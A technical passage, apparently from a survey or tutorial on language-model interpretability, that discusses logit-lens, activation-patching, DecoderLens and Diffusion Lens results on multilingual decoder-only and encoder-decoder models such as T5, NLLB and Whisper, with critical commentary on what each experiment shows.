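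Adding a vector differs from patching because the resulting state may not resemble one from any normal run. Nadaf also patched states between runs steered with vectors from different prompt wordings. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, this fully restored the correct outputs at one or more layers. These are the study's closest examples of patching revealing something that the lens misses, although the lens results come from the unsteered runs.

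### Do multilingual models think in English?

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues gave Llama 2 models from 2023 prompts such as a list of French words with Chinese translations, ending in "fleur". The correct continuation is "花", but in the middle layers the logit lens showed "flower". In the 80-layer version, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first 40 layers. The English word then dominated until about layer 70, and the Chinese word took over in the last ten layers. This pattern does not prove that the model translates the input into English, processes it in English, and translates the result back, though that explanation seems plausible because English made up 89.7% of the training data.

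Wendler and colleagues were more careful and measured how closely the hidden states aligned with the vocabulary's token directions, on a scale where a typical token scores 100%. The states scored around 20% until layer 70 and about 30% at the end. Most of each state would therefore have little effect on the next token if decoded at that layer, though later layers could still use it. They concluded that the model works with concepts that are "biased toward English" rather than with English words.

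A small change to the three-coordinate model shows how this could happen. Suppose the first two coordinates are the logits of "flower" and "花", and the concept of a flower is the vector (2, 1, 5), whatever the language of the prompt. The lens gives "flower" 2.7 times the probability of "花", although no layer has translated anything into English. Five-sixths of the vector's squared length is in the third coordinate, which the lens does not use.

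Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final output, here the Chinese word, and so would hide any English stage before it.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found similar lens results in newer models writing whole sentences. When the models wrote in Mandarin, the lens showed the English equivalents of 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, a model trained on 23 languages. This was most common for nouns and verbs. Schut and colleagues argue that the models make their main decisions in a space centred on English. As causal evidence, they report that vectors for steering a text towards a topic worked best when computed from English sentences, even when the output was in another language. But the models might just represent topics more cleanly in English, which would make the vectors less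 noisy.

Patching can test whether languages share a concept without decoding it into any word. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, took two translation prompts that differed in both the word and the languages. One asked Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German to Italian, and the other to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the last token's state from the first prompt into the second:

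| Layer patched | Output | What the patch transferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | Neither language nor concept |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian | Language |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian | Language and concept |

At the end of the prompt, the model therefore seems to determine the output language a few layers before the concept appears. This does not show that the concept is independent of language, because the model could also have separate concepts for each language and a separate translation step for each pair of languages.

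To distinguish these possibilities, Dumas and colleagues took prompts with the same concept in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and averaged the states at the word to be translated. They patched the average into the corresponding position of the French-to-Chinese prompt, at a given layer and all later ones. The model became more likely to give the right Chinese word than when they used a state from a single language. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been a confusing mixture. Averaging over different prompts in the same language did not produce this gain, so it came from combining languages. They found the same improvement in several other models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3 8B and the 70B version of Llama 2.

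The result is evidence for a shared representation, but it does not show that it is equally close to every language. In the flower example, averaging the same vector (2, 1, 5) over five languages would give (2, 1, 5) again, and the lens would still show "flower". Wendler and colleagues' lens results and Dumas and colleagues' patching results are therefore compatible. A much stronger claim is that the model has to produce the English word before it can produce the Chinese one. One could test this by removing only the direction for "flower" from the middle layers and checking whether the Chinese translation gets worse.

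### A layer map for newer models

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used patching to separate language from content in three newer models. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the last token's state from the good run into the bad one. As controls, they used the state from a different sentence, the average state over all good runs, and the average difference between good and bad runs. If a patch works equally well with the state from a different sentence, it can't be transferring the original sentence's content.

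In Gemma 3 4B, patching from runs that translate into English had little effect before layer 15. Patching at layer 15 raised the similarity of the output to the English reference by 8.0 points on a scale of 100, and patching at layer 16 raised it by 28.5. States from the wrong sentence gave gains of 7.8 and 28.5, so the patches transferred only the language. At layer 17, states from the right sentence began to give larger gains than states from the wrong one.

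A reading test with four answer options showed more clearly when the content arrived. Patching in a state from the same question, in a language in which the model had answered it correctly, gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With a state from a different question, accuracy levelled off at 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Other target languages generally became transferable much later. The table gives the layer at which each effect begins.

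| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific non-English language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama the changes were gradual, so the one-layer gap between language and content is less meaningful there. Qian and Scherrer describe the early switch as an English default. The patches show that an English target becomes transferable early, but they don't quite show that the model defaults to English. In Gemma, targets in other widely used languages with Latin script also switched at layers 15 to 17.

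The late switches were also weak. Patching changed the output to the new language in at most 12% of cases for Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish and 8% for Ukrainian and Russian, compared with 68% to 94% for English. However, Dumas and colleagues could switch Llama 2 from Chinese to Italian at layer 12. One possible reason for the difference is that their experiment measured only the next token. Qian and Scherrer let the model write a whole translation, and every new token can still attend to the original target language in the prompt.

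The order may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues' study of factual recall found that the concept came before the language.

Qian and Scherrer found both kinds of mismatch again when they used sparse autoencoders to read Gemma's states. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features accounted for 91% to 95% of the direction that separates closely related languages, but changing the relevant features hardly affected the output language. At layers 15 and 16, patching the whole state switches the output to English, but 50 features accounted for only about half of the corresponding direction, and adding or removing selected features did not reproduce the switch. Qian and Scherrer caution that a null result at the last token does not exclude an effect at other positions.

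### Readable information that did not lead to corrections

Even clearly readable information can be hard to use for correcting a model. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 descriptions of patients and messages from them, 144 of which described a hazard. The model flagged 65 of the hazards (45%) in its written answers. Linear probes on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

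Basu and colleagues describe the difference as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions, but the two numbers measure different things. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, while the 45% depends on the model's threshold for calling a case hazardous. The data also made the probe's task easier. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished these two sources would score about 0.83.

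The logit lens did not reveal the hazards. Words such as "emergency" and "ambulance" ranked about 13,000th on average at the last layer, even in cases that the model flagged correctly. This is weak evidence about whether the state encoded the hazard, because the lens shows candidates for the next token, and an answer of up to 300 tokens need not begin with "emergency".

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the 79 missed hazards. In what they call activation patching, they added the average difference between states from detected and missed cases at layer 22, rather than copying a state from another run. At strength 1 this corrected 6 misses but broke 6 correct detections, and at strength 5 it corrected 16 and broke 5. The most successful method added a similar direction at layer 23 with strength 10, correcting 19 misses (24%) and breaking 4 detections. Setting 20 hazard-related features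 of a sparse autoencoder to the values typical of detected cases changed no verdicts.

Later layers don't necessarily use a direction that separates two groups of cases on average, and a single direction may be too crude for hazards ranging from drug interactions to suicide risk. Copying a whole state from a closely matched case would test more directly whether the model's answer depends on what the probe detects. The original scoring rules also failed to recognise warnings such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". Better rules raised the model's measured detection rate before any intervention from 45% to 73%, so about half of the 79 misses that the interventions were supposed to correct were scoring errors.

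## Reading the encoder of an encoder-decoder model

Nearly all the experiments so far used decoder-only models, in which a hidden state at any layer is a partial sum of the vector that the unembedding receives. In encoder-decoder models such as T5, NLLB and Whisper, this is true only of the decoder, where the logit lens gives an early prediction of the next output token, as it does in GPT-2.

The logit lens doesn't have the same meaning for an encoder state as for a decoder state, because an encoder state can reach the unembedding only through cross-attention and the decoder's layers. An encoder position also has no next token to predict. With the input "The Colosseum is in Rome", there is no reason to expect the state at "in" to favour "Rome", because the encoder can already attend to that word at the next position. Encoder-only models such as BERT are different because they are trained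 to predict masked words at those words' positions.

### Projecting an encoder state anyway

T5's encoder and decoder have the same width, so a researcher can apply the unembedding to an encoder state and get words. What these words mean depends on which embedding matrices the model shares.

| Model | Input embeddings of encoder and decoder | Unembedding |
|---|---|---|
| Original T5 | one shared matrix | the same matrix |
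| T5 v1.1, Flan-T5, mT5 | one shared matrix | a separate matrix |
| T5Gemma | two separate matrices | the decoder's input matrix |
| T5Gemma 2 | one shared matrix | the same matrix |

The documentation of T5X, Google's training library for these models, lists the separate unembedding among the changes in T5 version 1.1. Flan-T5, which Google trained further to follow instructions, and the multilingual mT5 also have a separate unembedding. Zhang and colleagues returned to a single matrix for embedding and unembedding in T5Gemma 2. In their test on a 2-billion-parameter encoder and decoder, this cut the embedding parameters from 1,180 million to 590 million and lowered the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points.

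When the unembedding is also the encoder's input embedding, projecting an encoder state measures how similar the state is to each token's input vector. Ignoring normalisation, and with $e_i$ for the embedding of the token at position $i$, the score of token $t$ is

$$h_i^l\cdot e_t = e_i\cdot e_t + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\big(\mathrm{attn}_i^k+\mathrm{mlp}_i^k\big)\cdot e_t$$

The first term is usually largest when $t$ is the input token itself, so the early layers should return the input token because the encoder has not yet added much to it. GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, but its states move away from the input token after a single layer because it is trained to predict the next token at every position. T5's encoder is not trained to do this. If "Rome" did appear at the position of "Colosseum", the encoder would have added something that resembles the embedding of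 "Rome", but this would not be a prediction.

With a separate unembedding, even this interpretation fails, because training has only ever applied that matrix to decoder states. The input embedding is then the better choice for reading an encoder state. There is related evidence from decoder-only models. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, a visualisation tool, report that in Mistral and Llama, which have separate matrices, earlier layers are more readable through the input embedding and later ones through the unembedding. Their tool therefore blends the two according to depth:

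$$W^{(l)} = \Big(1-\frac{l}{L}\Big)W_{\text{in}}^{\top} + \frac{l}{L}\,W_{\text{out}}$$

An encoder gives no reason to blend in this way, because its last layer does not lead directly to the unembedding.

Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, studied ELF, a model that generates text by turning noise into vectors like those a frozen T5 encoder produces. A final pass through ELF's network converts the vectors into words. When Du and Ma replaced this pass with a trained affine map applied to each position separately, the map produced the same word 97.2% of the time. This suggests that most vectors in T5's encoder space identify their own word without information from neighbouring positions. However, the map had to be trained, and the vectors came from ELF's generator, not from T5 encoding a text.

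Du and Ma also kept eight vectors in each text fixed and moved the others part of the way towards vectors from elsewhere. This changed between 1.1% and 2.4% of the full network's word choices at the fixed positions. The affine map's choices there could not change because it reads each position separately. A network that reads all positions together can therefore produce a word that can't be attributed to a single state. This also matters for the methods below.

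### Two normalisations and a missing factor of 32

Even in the decoder, where the logit lens is valid, applying the wrong final normalisation can distort the results. The T5 implementation in TransformerLens (2024), an interpretability software library, has separate final normalisations for the encoder and decoder. Each has its own learned scale for every coordinate, so using the encoder's in place of the decoder's can change which word ranks first.

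The second detail is a multiplication. When a T5 model uses one matrix for embedding and unembedding, it multiplies the normalised decoder state by one over the square root of its width $d$ before unembedding:

$$z = \frac{\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{dec}}(h^L)}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_U$$

If the entries of the state and of the embedding are both around 1 in size, the dot product of two unrelated vectors has a typical size of $\sqrt{d}$, and the factor $1/\sqrt{d}$ brings it back to about 1. For a width of 1,024 the factor is 1/32. Suppose that, with the factor applied, "Rome" leads "Paris" by 1 logit, which gives it a probability of 0.73 if these are the only two tokens. Without the factor the lead becomes 32 logits, and the probability differs from 1 by about $10^{-14}$. Token ranks and saturation layers are still correct, but probabilities and divergences are meaningless. In a patching experiment, omitting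 the factor changes recovery calculated from probabilities but not recovery calculated from logit differences, where the factor cancels.

The opposite mistake is to apply the factor to a model with a separate unembedding. In a model of width 1,024, this turns a lead of 4 logits into 0.125, and a probability of 0.98 into 0.53. Hugging Face's Transformers library did this for a time, after a code change broke the check that distinguishes the original T5 from version 1.1. Hugging Face's *Fix T5 v1.1 detection* corrected the error in early 2026 and added a test that sets up a model like Flan-T5. Someone who looked only at the most probable token would not have noticed the error. The factor is also specific to T5, so a model with a single embedding matrix doesn't necessarily use it.

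### DecoderLens

Langedijk and colleagues proposed to read the encoder using the part of the model that normally reads it. DecoderLens stops the encoder at layer $i$ and gives the decoder the states from that layer, at all positions:

$$\mathrm{DecoderLens}(w,i) = \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{enc}}(h_1^i,\dots,h_n^i)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the input and $n$ is its number of tokens. Every decoder layer then reads layer $i$ through cross-attention, and the decoder generates text as usual. When $i$ equals the number of encoder layers, this is the ordinary model. The method produces a whole answer or sentence instead of a list of words for each position, and it requires no training.

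Reading the encoder is easy with standard software. According to Hugging Face's *T5* documentation, the model can return the encoder's states after the embedding and after every layer, and it accepts precomputed encoder states as an argument. One has to apply the encoder's final normalisation to the intermediate states, but only once, because a second application would apply the learned scale again. To check the setup, one can confirm that the last layer reproduces the model's normal output.

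A standard cross-attention head distributes a total weight of one over the encoder positions, however poorly they match its query. T5Gemma 2 merges cross-attention with self-attention, so one softmax divides the weight between the encoder's states and the tokens written so far. If the intermediate encoder states that the lens supplies matched the queries poorly, the decoder would attend more to its own text, and the output would depend less on the encoder than usual.

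#### Capitals and logical formulas

Langedijk and colleagues first asked Flan-T5 (2022) for the capitals of the 193 member states of the United Nations. They tested models with 0.8, 3 and 11 billion parameters, each with 24 encoder layers. With normally capitalized prompts, at least one middle layer gave more correct answers than the top layer in all three models, but with lower-case prompts the top layer was best.

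The 3-billion-parameter model's outputs for Colombia show how irregular the sequence can be:

| Encoder layer | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | What |
| 3 and 8 | What is the capital of Colombia? |
| 12 | The capital of Colombia is Bogotá. |
| 16 | Colombians are a very friendly people. |
| 19 | Buenos Aires |
| 21 | colombia |
| 24 | bogota |

Langedijk and colleagues speculate that the model stores geographical knowledge in different places depending on capitalisation. The tokenizer splits 188 of the 193 lower-case names into several tokens, but only 87 of the capitalised ones, so the encoder may need more layers to combine the tokens of lower-case names. The advantage of the middle layers is also somewhat uncertain. Picking the best of many layers on the same 193 questions favours the middle layers, and the answers had to match a string, so differences in spelling or phrasing could count as errors.

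The second experiment used a small model that Langedijk and colleagues trained from scratch. It reads a logical formula with up to five variables and writes values that make the formula true, such as "a 0 d 1" for "exactly one of not-d and not-a", and it can leave out variables that don't matter. Its encoder and decoder have six layers each, and it solves 93% of new formulas. The encoder's states have 128 dimensions and the decoder's have 64, so in this model the unembedding cannot be applied directly to an encoder state.

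Each variable can be true, false or absent, so there are $3^5 - 1 = 242$ possible answers that name at least one variable. On average, 29% of them, the chance level, are correct for a given formula. The decoder did worse than chance with states from the embedding layer or the first two encoder layers, often giving values to variables that were not in the formula. With states from layer 3 onward, it did much better than chance.

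Layer 3 could solve formulas that only join variables with "and", but not those with "exactly one of", which depend on two variables together. On these it tended to set each variable to false if it occurred with a "not" and to true otherwise. It did this for at least one part of the formula in 87% of cases, and for both parts in 53%. Layer 4 brought the largest improvement on the other kinds of formula, but it still did worse on those whose parts depend on each other. About 20% of the outputs of layers 5 and 6 were the previous layer's answer with one or more variables removed. In 2.6% of cases, layer 5 gave a correct answer and layer 6 gave a wrong one.

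Langedijk and colleagues conclude that variables first collect local information and exchange it only in later layers. This is plausible, but the wrong values in the decoder's output need not come from the encoder. At layer 3, the state at "d" might encode only that the variable occurs with a "not", and the decoder might convert that into "d 0" because it normally receives states from the encoder's final layer.

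#### Translation and speech

NLLB-600M, a 2022 translation model with 12 encoder layers, showed a similar sequence across 1,012 sentences. Langedijk and colleagues translated between English and three languages with plenty of training data (Italian, French and Dutch) and two with little (Xhosa and Zulu). Output from the first half of the encoder was repetitive, and the earliest layers gave fluent sentences that had little to do with the source. Quality rose quickly around the middle, except in translations into Xhosa and Zulu. For a sentence about a man who appeared on the shopping channel QVC, the French output from layer 4 was about a television channel put up for sale. Layer 5 got the man and the channel right, layer 7 added the word "shopping", and layer 11 added that it was late in the year.

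The test of Whisper-medium, a 2022 speech model with 24 encoder layers, used 100 recordings in each of nine languages. The lowest layers typically gave no output. Later layers gave a few unrelated words, then long unrelated or repetitive sentences, and finally the transcription. One English speaker said "turning off gadgets that are not in use can save a lot of energy". Layers 9 and 11 gave "tornado", and layer 14 gave "tony i am glad you are here". Layer 15 gave the whole sentence with one mistake, "not news" for "not in use". The mistake remained until layer 20, which gave "not used", and layer 21 gave the right words. Accurate transcription generally needed fewer encoder layers than translation into English.

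### Does an answer from layer 8 mean that the encoder had computed it by then?

The decoder can do some of the computation itself, just as the model can after a Patchscopes insertion, so these sequences may not show when the encoder computes each answer. If the encoder state at "Colosseum" identifies only the landmark at layer 8, the decoder may still recall the city, in which case DecoderLens will output "Rome" from that layer. The decoder could also be recalling the capitals in Flan-T5. To do so, it would need the encoder states to identify only the country, and even the embeddings contain that information because the prompt names the country.

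The embeddings and their positions contain all the information the model receives about the input. When DecoderLens fails at layer 0 of the logic model, the information is therefore present, but the decoder can't use it in that form. DecoderLens tests whether this decoder can turn a layer's representations into the right output, not whether they contain the necessary information.

The NLLB and Whisper results depend heavily on the decoder. NLLB's encoder receives a tag for the source language, while the tag for the target language goes to the decoder. The encoder states for an English sentence are therefore the same whether the model translates it into French or Zulu. The decoder wrote good French but poor Zulu from the same middle layers, so the timing of the encoder's processing can't explain the difference. Langedijk and colleagues suggest that the decoder may handle unfamiliar states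 less well when it writes in languages with little data. Whisper's encoder also receives no information about whether the task is transcription or translation. Transcription therefore works from earlier layers because the decoder can transcribe from states that have had less processing, not because the encoder transcribes first and translates afterwards.

Fluent output is weak evidence too. When Langedijk and colleagues gave the logic model's decoder random noise, it still wrote variables with values in the right order. A decoder trained on well-formed text will produce such text from almost any input, and the content may come from its training data. For example, *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found the phrase "Kids are talking by the door" in the speech model Qwen2-Audio's output for 390 of 400 recordings.

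A failure also doesn't show that the encoder had not yet computed the answer. During training, the decoder reads only the top layer, and Langedijk and colleagues warn that earlier layers may encode the same information differently. This representational drift could explain why the answer for Colombia appeared at layer 12, disappeared at layers 16 to 21 and returned at layer 24. It could also explain the jump at layer 15 from "tony i am glad you are here" to a nearly perfect sentence. Layer 15 is unlikely to have recognised twelve words by itself. Earlier layers had probably encoded most of the information already, and layer 15 brought the states close enough to the form the decoder was trained to read.

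If the decoder transcribes a sentence correctly from layer 15, the encoder layers above 15 were not necessary for that sentence. This is a causal finding, because the lens removes those layers and the output is still correct. To check that the output reflects the input, one can give the decoder states from the same layer for a different input and measure how often it still produces the original answer. A trained map from layer $i$ to the top layer could reduce the drift, but it might then compute part of the answer itself, like the trained lenses described earlier.

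### Better transcripts from earlier layers

Leaving out the top layer sometimes helps, as with Flan-T5's capitals, so that layer must do more than add to what lower layers have worked out. In *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving out top layers could also help with languages that a speech model has not learned. They ran Whisper-large-v2, which has 32 encoder layers, on seven languages that they describe as unseen in training, although Whisper does have a language tag for Javanese. For each language and error measure, they chose the best layer between 24 and 32 on one set of recordings and tested it on another, to avoid inflating the results by choosing and testing on the same data.

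The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, and the character error rate is the same for characters. Lower rates are better. The best layer is in brackets.

| Language | Character errors, layer 32 | Character errors, best layer | Word errors, layer 32 | Word errors, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyz | 138.2% | 100.5% (24) | 194.3% | 106.6% (24) |
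| Irish | 85.5% | 79.2% (31) | 121.8% | 101.3% (24) |
| Javanese | 41.3% | 36.1% (29) | 90.8% | 87.3% (29) |
| Cebuano | 19.2% | 17.6% (29) | 54.4% | 52.9% (29) |
| Kabuverdianu | 35.1% | 34.4% (29) | 92.6% | 91.6% (29) |
| Sorani Kurdish | 57.2% | 57.2% (32) | 122.4% | 102.6% (25) |
| Asturian | 16.4% | 16.4% (32) | 58.7% | 59.6% (29) |

Five of the seven languages improved on both measures. However, an empty transcript would have an error rate of exactly 100%, so the largest gains, for Kyrgyz, took the model from far worse than an empty transcript to slightly worse than one. Wrong and missing words together cannot exceed 100%, so a rate of 194.3% means that the model inserted at least 94 extra words for every 100 in the correct transcript. Stopping at layer 24 may mainly have prevented such insertions. The same may be true of the word error rates for Irish and Sorani. The gains for Javanese,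 Cebuano and Kabuverdianu are more convincing evidence of better recognition, but they are small.

Shim and colleagues think that Whisper's last layers encode meaning in terms of the languages the model knows, which interferes with transcribing the sounds of other languages. In a Javanese example, the output from layer 32 contained many Indonesian words, while the output from layer 29 was closer to what the speaker said.

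They also have evidence that does not involve the decoder. They took a recording in one language and searched for its translation among recordings in another, using only the similarity of encoder states. With $X$ for the $m$ states of one recording and $Y$ for the $n$ states of the other, they matched each state with the most similar one on the other side and combined the two averages:

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\in X}\max_{y\in Y}x\cdot y,\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y\in Y}\max_{x\in X}x\cdot y,\qquad \mathrm{SeqSim}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

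Two recordings can match because they contain the same names or loanwords, so Shim and colleagues removed such sentences. They paired English, French and German with Chinese and Japanese, which left between 67 and 108 sentences for each pair. Representations from Whisper's last layers still matched the right translation far more often than chance. Of two similar open models, the one trained to translate speech did better than the one trained only to transcribe it. The last layers of an encoder trained on translation therefore seem to represent meaning across languages. It is less certain that this causes the transcription errors, because the lower error rates could also come from the decoder reacting differently to slightly unfamiliar states.

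### Diffusion Lens

Text-to-image models also have a text encoder whose output another network reads through cross-attention. That network is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and gradually turns it into an image. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, applied the same idea there:

$$I = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{enc}}(h^l)\big)$$

The resulting image $I$ shows what the diffusion model generates from encoder layer $l$. In the experiments, leaving out the final normalisation spoiled the images.

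Toker and colleagues studied two models from 2022 and 2023. Deep Floyd uses the encoder of T5-XXL without its decoder, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They generated images from every fourth layer. People and GPT-4V then answered about 66,000 questions about what the images showed.

In Deep Floyd, images of single objects generally became correct between layers 4 and 16, objects with a colour between 16 and 20, and pairs of coloured objects only around layers 20 to 24. The parts of a scene often appeared before the relation between them. For "A cake on a cloud", the image from layer 8 showed a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 showed clouds as frosting, and only the last layer showed the cake on a cloud. Toker and colleagues describe the early states as a "bag of concepts". Their main results include only prompts for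 which every image from the last layer was correct, so the curves had to reach 100% at that layer.

Common animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8, but uncommon ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, appeared mostly in the upper layers. Over successive layers, Deep Floyd often drew some animal first, then some mammal, then the right animal. Toker and colleagues see this as evidence that the encoder retrieves knowledge gradually, in contrast to studies that locate facts in particular layers.

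The diffusion model's training could explain the same pattern. Its training data included many captions about kangaroos and few about dik-diks, so it may recognise a kangaroo even from an unfamiliar intermediate state but need a nearly finished one for a dik-dik. Toker and colleagues say that the final normalisation, unlike a learned projection, adds no new information. That is true, but the diffusion model that follows it is a very large learned network. Since T5 also has its own decoder, one could read the same encoder states with both that decoder and the diffusion model. If a concept became readable at different layers, the difference would have to come from the models used to read the states.

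The lens may be more useful for examining errors. When Deep Floyd failed on simple prompts, such as a single coloured object, at least one of six earlier layers had produced a correct image in about 80% of cases. With that many layers, some would be correct by luck, so the figure doesn't establish that the encoder formed a correct representation and later lost it. Recurring errors on prompts with two coloured objects are easier to interpret. For "A black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer. This seems to come from a strong association between the two words, perhaps because "black bear" is such a common phrase. For "A green cat and a blue rocket", each object appeared correctly at some layer but never both together, so the error seems to come from combining them.

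The two encoders also differed in which object appeared first. In Deep Floyd, the object whose noun grammatically governs the other appeared first more often, regardless of word order (about 51% of prompts, compared with 34% to 36% for the other object). In Stable Diffusion, the object mentioned first in the prompt usually appeared first (55% to 58%, compared with 24% to 28%). Toker and colleagues suggest that T5's training on language makes it more sensitive to syntax. The causal mask in CLIP's text encoder may also contribute, because it prevents the state at the first noun from depending on the second.

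Later work examines smaller parts of the encoder. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) adapts the lens to single sublayers of image encoders, and *Follow the Flow* (2025) studies which positions of a text encoder carry the meaning of a word or phrase. In CLIP and Gemma, which both use causal masks, the most informative token was always the last one of the phrase. In T5, which has no causal mask, it could be any token of the phrase, and what determines its position is still unknown. In their standard form, DecoderLens and Diffusion Lens cannot show which positions carry the meaning, because they replace the states at all positions at once.

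## Patching across the encoder, cross-attention and decoder

Activation patching doesn't use the unembedding, so it works on both encoder and decoder states. But a patch spreads differently in an encoder-decoder model than in GPT-2, and a heatmap that would locate a computation in GPT-2 may not locate it in T5. Suppose a T5-style encoder receives "The Colosseum is in" followed by a sentinel token, which marks a blank that the decoder has to fill with "Rome". In the corrupted run, the encoder's input is about the Louvre instead.

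### Where to patch

Each decoder layer $m$ has its own matrices for turning the encoder output $E_j$ at input position $j$ into a key and a value:

$$k_j^m = E_j W_K^m,\qquad v_j^m = E_j W_V^m,\qquad c_t^m = \sum_j a_{tj}^m\, v_j^m\, W_O^m$$

Here $a_{tj}^m$ is the attention weight from decoder position $t$ to input position $j$, and $c_t^m$ is what one head adds to the decoder's residual stream. The cross-attention result is the sum of $c_t^m$ over heads.

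| Patch site | What changes downstream |
|---|---|
| Encoder state at one position, layer $l$ | All encoder positions above layer $l$, then the whole decoder |
| Encoder output $E_j$ | Keys and values for position $j$ in every decoder layer, at every generation step |
| Cross-attention key, one decoder layer | How that layer divides its attention among all input positions |
| Cross-attention value, one decoder layer | What that layer copies from position $j$, with its attention weights unchanged |
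| Cross-attention result at decoder position $t$ | Everything position $t$ takes from the input in that layer |
| Decoder state at position $t$ | Everything position $t$ has gathered so far from the input and from the text already written |

If the decoder has 24 layers and generates ten tokens, replacing one $E_j$ affects 240 cross-attention computations. The patch can show that an input position matters, but not which decoder layer or output token depends on it. To find the layer, we can patch $E_j$ for one decoder layer at a time and keep the original for the others. This is a simple form of path patching, because every decoder layer receives the encoder output directly.

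As in a decoder-only model, patching keys and values separately distinguishes where a head reads from what it copies.

Some patches succeed automatically. Replacing the encoder output at all positions gives the decoder the same encoder input as in the clean run, so the recovery must be 1 as long as the decoder has generated the same tokens in both runs. Replacing all encoder states at any layer has the same effect. These patches can't show where information is located, but they are a good test of the code.

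### A corrupted word reaches every encoder position

Because an encoder has no causal mask, every position can differ between the two runs from the first layer on. If we restore only the state at "Colosseum", the other positions still contain traces of the Louvre. The decoder can read those traces directly, and higher encoder layers can copy them back into the restored position. Denoising can therefore understate what a position contributes. Noising can understate it too, because information about the Colosseum survives at other positions.

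Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, estimated how much encoders mix their inputs. For each layer, they estimated each position's share from how close its contribution was to the resulting vector, then multiplied the shares through the layers. By this measure, 41% of an encoder output vector came from the token at the same position in a six-layer German–English model, and just over 47% in a 12-layer multilingual model from 2021, so more than half came from other positions. The method does not intervene on the model, and other methods can give different estimates. An earlier study of an encoder-only model put the token's own share at about 10%, even though the token could be identified from its final state 93% of the time.

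Some more recent encoders don't mix all positions in every layer. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of every six layers in T5Gemma 2 limit attention to a sliding window. In a long input, the effect of a corrupted word therefore reaches distant positions either through the full-attention layers (6, 12, 18 and so on) or in several shorter steps through the sliding-window layers.

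Gu and colleagues also describe how changing a question that follows an image has different effects in the two architectures. In the decoder-only Gemma 3, the image tokens cannot attend to the question, so their states stay the same. In T5Gemma 2, the image tokens can attend to the question, so changing it can alter all their states.

### Why an encoder heatmap can be flat

Suppose the MLP of encoder layer 5 writes the city at the last token of "Colosseum", no other encoder layer contributes, and a head in decoder layer 19 copies the city from there. If we ignore traces at other positions, restoring the state at that token after layer 2 recovers the answer because layer 5 then computes the city again. Restoring it after layer 5, 12 or 24 also recovers the answer because the state already contains the city. The heatmap therefore shows full recovery in every encoder layer, although only layer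 5 computed the city.

In the decoder-only example from earlier sections, patching the landmark stopped working once the layer-20 head had copied the city to "in". The encoder has no such cut-off, because the decoder reads only the finished encoder output. We should therefore expect a flat band across the encoder layers whenever the decoder reads the answer from the subject's position.

Patching one MLP's output at a time avoids part of this problem. In the example, only patching the layer-5 MLP would restore the city. But real MLP outputs can also carry information about the subject without recalling any fact. If an MLP in layer 15 only strengthens the directions that identify the Colosseum, restoring its output in a run with a corrupted name would still help the decoder.

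### Decoder prefixes and unequal lengths

The decoder's prefix, the text written so far, can contain part of the answer. Suppose the model has to complete a French sentence with a country's name. Japan requires "au" and France requires "en", so a prefix ending in "au" rules out France. If we force this prefix in both runs, the corrupted run is closer to the clean answer before any patching. If we let each run write its own prefix, a patch to the encoder has to counteract the effect of the text the decoder has already written.

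The effect of a patch is harder to isolate in longer answers. Once a patch has changed the first token, the decoder's self-attention carries that change into all later steps, so a change in the second token is no longer due to the patch alone. The safest place to measure the effect is the first token where the two answers differ, with the same prefix before it.

How much the decoder relies on its prefix also varies. When Ferrando and colleagues inserted an unknown token into the prefix of their German–English model, some translations became completely unrelated to the source, and the source sentence's estimated contribution fell sharply in those cases. In the multilingual model, the source contributed much less when translating from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. A weak effect from an encoder patch may therefore mean that the decoder is making little use of the source,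 rather than that the patched position lacks the information.

As in a decoder-only model, positions do not correspond if the two inputs differ in length. One can still swap the whole encoder output, since cross-attention accepts any number of positions, but the padding mask must match the new output. Patching the last decoder position also avoids the problem, because every run has a last position.

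### Factual recall in mT5

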